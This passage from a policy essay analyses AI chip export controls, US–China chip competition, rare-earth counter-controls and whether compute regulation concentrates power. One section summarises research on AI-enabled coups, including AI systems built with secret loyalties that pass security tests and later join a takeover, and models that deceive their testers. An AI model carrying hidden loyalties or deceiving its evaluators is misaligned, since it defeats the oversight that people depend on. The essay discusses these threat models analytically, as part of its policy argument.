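The loss estimates partly support the first part, because both the 2022 industry study and Bloomberg Economics expect China to lose a larger share of its output than the United States. But American export rules are weakening this protection. A Chinese designer that can order only 28-nanometre chips from TSMC has less to lose if the advanced plants stop. Much of the remaining cost to China would come from lost trade and sanctions, which would follow an attack even if Taiwan made no chips. Economic losses do not reliably prevent wars either, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed. Pham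 and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, attribute the deterrent effect to the whole production network behind TSMC, including ASML, rather than to the foundry alone.

Lyle Goldstein, an analyst who favours American military restraint, argues in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) that TSMC's American investment could give the United States a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan and help draw it into a war with a nuclear power. He thinks that guarding factories cannot justify that risk. The dependence that reassures Taipei could therefore also endanger the United States, because an American president would face great pressure to intervene if it failed to deter China.

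Richards and Hanacek argue in *The Cost of Abandoning Taiwan* that letting China take the island would end American leadership in computing and damage allies' trust. Part of their case is that China would gain an unmatched advantage in making AI hardware. This assumes that Taiwan's chip plants would survive a conquest and keep working without foreign parts, which is doubtful. Their argument that the United States would lose its supply of Taiwanese chips is much stronger.

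American officials appear to feel the pull Goldstein describes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called Taiwan the biggest threat to the world economy and said that losing its chips would be "an economic apocalypse". But Goldstein acknowledges that a plant in Arizona should reduce the need to defend plants in Taiwan. The trap is dangerous mainly while American plants still need Taiwanese packaging, suppliers and engineers. If they no longer did, both the shield and the trap would weaken.

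That point seems distant. The historian Chris Miller, quoted by Fan, rejects the claim that the United States is hollowing out Taiwan's chip industry and says the industry has never done better. Dan Kim, former chief economist of the US office that distributed chip subsidies, says in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that the subsidies were never meant to free the United States from its dependence on Taiwan. One measure of success discussed there is how quickly supply could recover from a disruption. By that measure, packaging in Arizona may matter more than another chip plant. TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor in June 2026 to expand packaging in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Until enough of that capacity opens, AI chips made in Phoenix may still have to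 go to Taiwan for packaging before they reach American data centres.

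## China's domestic chips and counter-controls

US chip rules restrict China more than any other large economy. Critics argue that the rules will gradually weaken US control over access to chips, because a country that cannot buy chips will learn to make them. China also controls materials that other countries need, and it has written export rules much like the American ones.

### How refusal could speed up substitution

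The argument that refusing to sell chips to China strengthens its chipmakers has four steps. First, a refusal removes a supply that Chinese companies had taken for granted. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how the 2022 restrictions ended the "safe default" of plentiful Nvidia chips and made it rational for Chinese developers to look elsewhere first. Second, Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would never have chosen their weaker products. Third, assured demand attracts money from the state and investors. The Business Times reported that shares in the foundry SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent the day after the US government released its November 2026 rule, while those of the AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent. Finally, manufacturers learn to make better chips by producing them in volume, and programmers who have to use the chips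 find and fix faults in the software.

Two of these steps depend little on American policy. China set up its main state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad US controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips even without US restrictions, for instance by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

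The last step needs factories that can produce in volume, and US policy limits substitution at this step. Banning Nvidia chip sales to China sends customers to Huawei, but banning sales of lithography machines and memory limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. People debating whether "the controls" work often treat these two policies as one.

### Performance, manufacturing and memory

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Its Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, is about half as fast on 8-bit numbers as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027.

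Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's once price is taken into account. Assuming $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Epoch AI finds that the B300 does 3.4 times as much computation per dollar but offers no more memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip moves data to and from memory) per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more than computing speed when a model is generating answers. Huawei also partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting far more of them into one system than Nvidia does, but Tom's Hardware reports that a Huawei system of 384 processors draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia one.

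SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment. Epoch AI doubts China will have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030, and expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process by then.

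SMIC does not publish its yield, but simple arithmetic shows why it matters. If defects fall at random, the yield of a die with area A is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose, as Epoch AI does for illustration, that 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. D is then about 0.26 per square centimetre, and the yields of larger dies follow:

665 square millimetres: e^(−0.26 × 6.65) = 18 per cent

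400 square millimetres: e^(−0.26 × 4.00) = 35 per cent

Huawei used smaller dies in its 2026 AI chips than in its 2025 ones. On these assumptions, the change doubles the share of each wafer that ends up in working chips, though each die holds less circuitry.

SMIC also makes chips slowly. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to completion, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. This slows improvements to the manufacturing process, because engineers wait longer to see whether a change has worked.

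Factory capacity for processors is not the tightest limit, however. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and thought the millions of Ascend dies in its baseline forecast would need at most 20,000 of those.

Memory is the tightest constraint on China's domestic chips. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and other foreign makers before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, devoted only about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 a month in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

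Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The last column below is calculated from the chips' speeds.

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, available from Chinese makers | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and smuggled stacks | about 340,000 |
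| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | about 40,000 |

More than two fifths of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory, and most of that memory comes from a stock that is running out. About a seventh of the computing power comes from chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI describes its smuggling figures as highly speculative.

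Huawei plans to get round its manufacturing limits by stacking two layers of circuitry, a method it calls LogicFolding. Most of the machines that bond the layers fall outside US export controls. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, earned about 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the last quarter. But Huawei will use the method only in phone chips until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to ship stacked AI chips made with a better manufacturing process in 2028.

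### China's share of the world's AI compute

Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. Feith cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 per cent from the Institute for Progress. These estimates depend heavily on whether they include foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

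By two rough estimates, this output would be 2.5 to 2.7 per cent of the world total in 2026. Suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales grow about 2.5 times a year. At that rate they would ship about 33 million in 2026, which would make Huawei's share 2.7 per cent. Alternatively, if Nvidia keeps the 65.5 per cent of shipments it had at the end of 2025, the world total would be 35 million and Huawei's share 2.5 per cent. Huawei had 2.9 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, so although its production is growing quickly, it is growing no faster than other suppliers' production.

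Estimates of China's total compute vary more widely. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies had openly bought about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, just over 5 per cent of the world total. In April 2026 it added smuggled Nvidia chips to its data, and its median estimate of 660,000 of them raises the share to about 8 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs data and attributes to China about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022, including chips made there.

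ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including computing that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, which Epoch AI's figures leave out. A companion ChinaTalk article estimates demand instead of supply and gets 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the second author already knew the first result and admits to a good deal of guesswork.

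### Models on Chinese chips

Chinese developers mostly use domestic chips to run models and Nvidia chips to train them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's 2026 production, and it would give the site the computing power of about 81,000 H100s.

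DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, CANN, which is years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

Other companies report training on Chinese chips. Huawei said in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of its Ascend chips, and the state-owned operator China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on domestic hardware. Both had an interest in advertising the result. Still, large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, though a commercial developer that can get Nvidia chips usually has little reason to attempt it.

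### What still arrives from abroad

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

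Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would be rented in foreign data centres and only 7 per cent smuggled. The two organisations' smuggling shares are not directly comparable, because one is a share of the chips in China in 2025 and the other is a forecast that also counts rented capacity. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available, over three times ChinaTalk's total for China. That figure is an upper limit on Chinese use rather than an estimate of it. If BIS enforces the November rule, Chinese companies will lose much of what was expected to be their largest foreign source of compute, though they can still rent inside the United States.

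Licensed sales are harder to measure. US officials said in July 2026 that exports of Nvidia's H200 to China had been "minimal", yet customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would buy about 263,000 H200s, which would have more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei makes in an average quarter of 2026.

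Both statements can be true because they differ in scope. The revenue figure sorts customers by head office, wherever the equipment goes, so it would include a Chinese manufacturer that puts Nvidia chips into servers for export. It can also include graphics cards, networking equipment and chips for cars. The official statement covered one product sent to one country. The $7.9 billion is therefore weak evidence of how much AI compute China received. It also doesn't disprove Huawei's claim that Ascend now outsells Nvidia inside China, although Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that nobody has independently verified that claim.

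### Beijing's limits on foreign chips

H200 exports may have been small partly because Beijing didn't want the chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips. In January 2026, just as Washington relaxed its policy, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, though Beijing later approved some orders. Tom's Hardware reports a push for domestic suppliers to meet up to 80 per cent of demand.

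An H200 sale to a Chinese company therefore needs permission from both governments. Beijing's limits also weaken the claim that American refusals to sell chips created Huawei's market, since Beijing was refusing some of the same chips.

### Did the controls slow China or build a rival?

Feith, who supports the controls, points out that China's best chips are falling further behind. Those who think the controls have backfired note that Huawei expects its sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, and that Nvidia may never win back some customers.

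If Huawei could sell more chips than it makes, neither allowing more Nvidia sales now nor forbidding them would change its output. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has said that domestic demand exceeds what the company can supply. Huawei has also raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing a shortage of components, according to the Russian edition of Inc. Both support the view that controls on chipmaking machines and memory are holding Huawei back, rather than a lack of customers.

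Nvidia's presence in China could matter more once memory is plentiful, because Huawei would then need buyers. Nvidia's absence is already helping Huawei improve its software, because developers with no alternative report its faults. Epoch AI thinks this improvement has only begun. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it expects Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

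The quality of Chinese models is weaker evidence for either side. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan said they were several months or more behind American models, and attributed the gap to a shortage of money as well as the export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, so a Chinese developer would have been outspent even with unlimited access to Nvidia chips.

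So far the controls have slowed Chinese production far more than they have sped it up. They have also given Huawei time to build a customer base. This hurts Nvidia but does not yet give China an independent supply of chips. There would be good reason to revise this judgement if a leading Chinese developer trained its main model on Ascend chips with Chinese memory, or if Huawei exported chips in volume.

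### Rare earths and rules with foreign reach

China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China's share alone gives refining a country-level Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 8,281, about the same as that of advanced chip packaging. The magnets are used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, as well as the machines that make chips.

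In October 2025 Beijing announced controls on foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares them with longstanding US controls on chips. The Chinese threshold was much lower than the American one, at 0.1 per cent of a product's value, so $1,000 of rare earths would have brought a $1 million machine under Chinese law. Officials were to judge exports for advanced chipmaking case by case.

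China suspended these provisions before they took effect, as part of a trade truce with Washington. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. It kept its April 2025 licence requirement for seven other rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets. Licensing can slow deliveries without a formal ban, and US officials have complained that magnets are arriving more slowly and in smaller volumes than they expected.

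Beijing has also made it risky for companies to obey American rules. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government penalise organisations that help carry out foreign measures it considers discriminatory, and lets Chinese companies sue them. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, because the chips were probably made with American technology. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that anyone who enforced the warning might break Chinese law. A multinational company could therefore face a penalty from one government for obeying the other. TSMC's quick suspension of Chinese orders after the November 2026 rule suggests that chipmakers fear the US government more than China's.

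### The response to the November rule

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported the same day that the Ministry of Commerce had threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

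Beijing could have carried out the threat simply by letting the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension for two months, until about two weeks after the trade truce ends. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser notes that the licensing requirements and a ban on sales for US military use remain.

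The decision does not show that Beijing has accepted the rule, because China may be saving the minerals as leverage for the truce negotiations. But a lasting ban would weaken that leverage by pushing other countries to build refineries, much as chip controls have pushed China to develop its own chips.

### Who can refuse whom

| Buyer and product | Can Washington refuse? | Can Beijing refuse? |
|---|---|---|
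| Chinese company buying an H200 | Yes, through licences | Yes, through purchase limits |
| Chinese company buying an Ascend | Only indirectly, by limiting machines and memory | Yes |
| Malaysian company buying an Nvidia chip | Yes, through licences | Only indirectly, by limiting materials |
| Malaysian company buying an Ascend | It can threaten penalties | Yes, and Huawei has few to spare |

The United States and China are now both gatekeepers, but the United States is much stronger. It can deny compute to almost any country. China can deny chips to its own companies and materials to everyone else, but a materials shortage would take time to reduce the supply of chips.

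The United States and China do little to limit each other's power over chip supply, because few customers refused by one can turn to the other. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but Xu has said that it plans no large exports and will send limited numbers of chips only to countries with an urgent need. A Malaysian data centre without an American licence therefore has almost no other supplier, and a Chinese developer that wants the best chips has to satisfy both governments.

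## Whether power would be more concentrated without compute controls

If the United States and China repealed all their chip rules, a few companies in the two countries would still own most AI hardware and build the leading models. A fair test therefore compares compute controls with realistic alternatives. Governments could leave compute uncontrolled and rely on competition law, contracts and criminal law. They could adopt mass surveillance, which Bostrom illustrated with recording devices that everyone wears around the neck. Or one government could become the only developer of the most capable models through a state-run project like the Manhattan Project.

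### Four regimes compared

| Regime | Who can refuse access | Who can see what | Who can act without others' consent | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | Chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers, each for its own customers | Companies see their customers' usage and, for chatbots, their messages | The head of a leading AI company | Rivals catch up, or a court breaks up the company |
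| Compute controls | The same companies, plus officials who can bind all of them at once | Officials also see who owns, rents and resells chips | The head of the government that issues licences | The government repeals the rules |
| Mass surveillance | The police, for any activity | The police see what everyone does | Whoever commands the police | Opponents must organise while the police watch them |
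| Single state-run project | The government that runs it | Project staff see everything, outsiders very little | The head of the government or the project | The legislature cuts off the money, or the project shares its models |

Without compute controls, AI companies can already see much of what users do with their models. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company decided against it. The blogger Scott Alexander cites this case in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) to argue that people who fear surveillance through chip rules overlook the surveillance they already live with.

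Governments can also block AI developers without chip rules. According to Alexander, the US government banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model over fears that it would help hackers and terrorists, then lifted the ban after the company promised more safeguards.

The regimes differ most in how easily a later government could undo them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give contrasting precedents in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. At other times Americans have accepted more government power, as when terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance.

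Chip export rules are more like the encryption rules, because Nvidia, foreign governments and cloud customers have reasons to press for repeal. A switch built into chips would be harder to undo, since it would remain in every installed chip and a later government could reactivate it. A state-run project would be harder still to reverse if the rest of the government came to depend on its models.

### What a legal veto adds to market power

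Unlike a company's refusal to supply, a legal veto binds every supplier at once and carries penalties for anyone who ignores it, and the official who uses it loses nothing. Compute controls add this veto to existing market power. They also use that market power, because the rules are easy to enforce when there are only a few suppliers.

Suppose a developer can approach n suppliers, each of which refuses with probability q, independently of the others. An official separately forbids the sale with probability v. The developer's chance of getting no compute is

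1 − (1 − v) × (1 − qⁿ)

The table uses invented values of 20 per cent for q and 5 per cent for v.

| Suppliers available | No compute, without a veto | No compute, with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.03% |

The veto makes the most difference to developers with several suppliers, who could otherwise turn to another supplier if one refused them. A developer with only one supplier was already exposed. The table probably overstates how safe customers are without a veto, because suppliers' refusals are not fully independent. A shortage at TSMC, for instance, affects nearly all of them.

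Controls could also weaken market power, for instance by reserving chips for newcomers, but current US rules do not. They make it easier for American-owned operators than for Malaysian ones to equip a data centre in Malaysia.

### The case that power concentrates anyway

Few organisations can pay to train a leading model, and the cost is rising. Alexander puts the cost of recent open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) at more than $100 million, and asks whether any company would give away a model that cost $10 billion in 2030. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Demand for AI output also seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. When capacity is scarce, its owners decide whose work runs, and five companies own about 70 per cent of it.

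The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from a similar worry in "Plan A", its proposal for American and Chinese chip regulation. The group expects that if AI stays under human control, one company will probably win the current race and might then collect much of the income that people now earn from work. The company's government might merge with it or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government.

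*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a very small group could use AI to seize a state. A conventional coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Advanced AI could remove that need. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems the army later buys, such as robots that pass security tests and then take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the best models for themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

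Their argument assumes that AI will become good enough to do this work, that governments will come to rely on it, and that courts, legislatures and rivals will not react in time. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the second assumption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that organisations adopt AI slowly and give it important tasks only after it has performed reliably on minor ones. This is a good reply to the idea that an army would quickly hand over its weapons, but a weaker one to the risk of secret loyalties, because a system built to deceive its testers would behave well on minor tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers can examine a model's internals, but this helps only if the examiners are independent of the people who planted the loyalty.

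Compute controls would address only part of this danger. A cap on the largest developers' compute could prevent one of them from gaining a commanding lead, and usage records might expose a secret training run. But Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of government as well as company executives, and export licensing gives more power to the executive branch. Their remedies include auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing the most capable systems among several parties, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers. A licensing system that approved only a few developers would make the last two harder.

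### The case that controls create the concentration they fear

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to proposals for licensing the development of advanced models. Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made impossible to misuse, so a regulator that wants to rule out misuse must keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But people with full access could adapt the model and use it to build better ones, which would make them far more powerful than everyone else. Those left out would try to steal the model, train their own or get jobs that give them access. The licensing board, which decides who may build such models, would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

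Howard would regulate how people use AI instead. He argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. His own account of theft weakens this argument, because if thieves can copy a model easily, a company that has built a dangerous one has already created a risk, whatever it intends to do with it.

His objection to restricted services also applies without licensing, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already choose to keep their best models behind such services. A rule that allowed only approved companies to train models would have the drawback of turning a commercial advantage into a legal one, but repealing it would not give anyone else full access to the models.

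Howard's belief that others could join the race also looks weaker than it did in 2023. He estimated that training cost about $100 million and noted that even the smallest company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest had $7 billion in revenue, which would not be enough to pay for a $10 billion training run.

He also argued that governments cannot enforce compute limits, because volunteers could link their gaming PCs over the internet to train a model. This has worked only at a small scale so far. According to Alexander, the largest successful run reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

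Adam Thierer's objection concerns governments more than companies. He argued on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2023) that policymakers risk accepting a real existential danger, authoritarian control over computation and science, to avoid a hypothetical one from powerful AI. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports his view that stopping unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance. His R Street Institute study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), adds that global control would probably fail because no major power will give up AI capabilities while its adversaries pursue them.

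Alexander replies that the United States already regulates drugs such as Xanax much as Plan A would regulate chips. Factories and pharmacies must register, submit to inspections and record sales, which causes paperwork and occasional shortages but has not created a police state. He adds that chip factories would be easier to control because there are fewer of them. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden, though an expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th.

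The comparison works for surveillance but much less well for power. Plan A would eventually let either Washington or Beijing halt work on the chips, whereas a drug regulator does not decide which countries may have medicine and cannot stop patients from using pills they have already bought. Thierer's doubt about international agreement matters less for export controls than for a treaty, because Washington can impose them without China's consent. This makes export controls easier to adopt and concentrates the power in one state.

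Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for defences that depend on keeping AI in few hands, including chip export controls. They argue that having fewer developers reduces competition, and that a flaw in one widely used model can expose every product built on it, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers also lose the close access that safety work requires. As training gets cheaper, authorities need increasingly intrusive monitoring to catch each new developer. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued this in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology).

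In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept chip export controls as a "modest" intervention but doubt that the controls keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Nuclear controls had some success because weapons need enriched uranium, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no physical equivalent for AI. Advocates of compute governance would answer that advanced chips are that equivalent, and China's difficulty in making them supports this view. But chips are a bottleneck only for training and running models, not for copying finished ones.

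The essay also gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification: it acts on expected harms, it burdens people who are not responsible for them, and it bypasses normal government procedure. The remote access rule of November 2026 has all three to some degree. BIS acted on what Chinese developers might do, imposed duties on data centre operators in other countries, and put the rule into effect before receiving public comments. By these criteria, export controls are becoming less modest.

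Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation looks appealing, perhaps necessary, if AI becomes a superintelligence that humans struggle to control. Their case against it therefore depends on AI developing like earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start does not prove that it will, since an abnormal technology's effects could also be gradual at first.

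### Buterin's defensive technologies

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, wants to reduce the need for a central guardian. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls his approach decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Governments, companies and volunteers would speed up technologies that protect people, such as air filtration against pathogens and more secure software, relative to those that help attackers. The approach assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers and will adopt the new protections.

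The evidence on this assumption is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that defenders benefited too because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw the model. Browser makers can respond by distributing fixes faster, but a hospital with old software may be unable to.

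On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin acknowledged that decentralisation would fail if someone made a sudden leap, perhaps a discovery that multiplies available compute by 100, that let them find every further improvement first and "take over everything". Widely shared defences might then come too late.

Buterin suggests a switch that could cut the world's compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, if legal liability were not enough. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the signatories could not keep one company running while stopping its rival. This design would give officials much more power to stop AI than export licences do, but almost no power to choose winners. Using the switch would halt harmless work along with dangerous work, so the signatories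 might hesitate even in a real emergency.

### How long a chokepoint holds

The lag between open and closed models gives some idea of how quickly capabilities spread beyond the control of the companies that first develop them. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had measured a lag of about three months.

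The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. An analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. The newsletter Interconnects notes that standard tests use simple set-ups, although developers train models to work inside more complex coding tools.

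Training compute explains surprisingly little of the gap. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, of which the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
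| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, and a restricted developer has 1/k of the leader's compute. If compute were the only constraint, the restricted developer would be behind by

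t = ln k ÷ ln g

With k = 11 and an assumed g = 3, the calculated delay is about 2.2 years, but the observed delay was roughly a quarter of that. Published research probably explains part of the difference, and developers can also train on the answers of stronger models. The delay therefore depends partly on how much the leading companies publish and sell, which chip rules do not control. It could grow if those companies kept their best models private.

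The November 2026 threshold would not stop a run of this size. A Chinese developer renting 757 H100s in a foreign data centre, the most the threshold allows, could perform 5.8 × 10^24 operations in just under ten months at 30 per cent utilisation. The developer would also need compute for experiments and for serving its customers, so the threshold would still slow it down.

Costs also fall quickly. Alexander reports that the price of computation falls by about 30 per cent a year. If the amount needed for a fixed capability also falls by two-thirds each year, a $500 million training run would cost about $117 million after one year, $27 million after two and $6 million after three. Alexander puts the annual fall in the price of using AI, measured per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes), at about 98 per cent. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a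 consumer graphics card matched leading models within a year.

A compute chokepoint therefore delays the spread of any particular capability by months or a few years, but its effect on the scale of AI use lasts longer. A company that downloads an open model still needs many chips to serve millions of customers or run thousands of AI agents at once. Officials who control those chips can influence which companies and countries grow, even after everyone has access to similar models.

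### Facts that would decide the comparison

The answer depends mostly on how far ahead the leading developer is, counting models it keeps private. Epoch AI compares models that outsiders can test, so a company could have a larger lead internally. If rivals remain a few months behind, a world without controls would have several very powerful companies but probably no single winner, and Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case. A lead of several years, or the kind of leap Buterin described, would favour the argument made by Davidson and colleagues.

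Open-weight models depend on a few large companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to fund them. If those companies stop because of the cost or on Beijing's orders, much of the decentralisation that critics of controls rely on would disappear even without an American rule. Plan A would ban new open-weight models from 2030 but require companies to publish their training methods. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander, who is sympathetic, warns that a government could adopt the ban without the publishing requirement.

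The effect on concentration also depends on whom the controls restrict. Rules that hold back Chinese developers and small foreign companies do little to stop an American company from pulling ahead, and may help it. A compute cap on the leading developers, including those in the country that imposes it, would reduce the concentration that Davidson and colleagues fear. The United States now limits compute by nationality, and China limits which foreign chips its companies may buy, but neither has capped the compute of its own leading developers.

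## Tests of a compute regime other than privacy

Supporters of chip controls often defend them by saying that nobody has to watch individuals. By this test, a compute regime is acceptable if it leaves private people unobserved. The test protects against a serious harm, because officials who hold information about people can copy it, combine it with other records and use it for purposes nobody mentioned when they collected it. People who expect the police to read their messages also become less willing to criticise the police, which makes surveillance harder to end than to begin.

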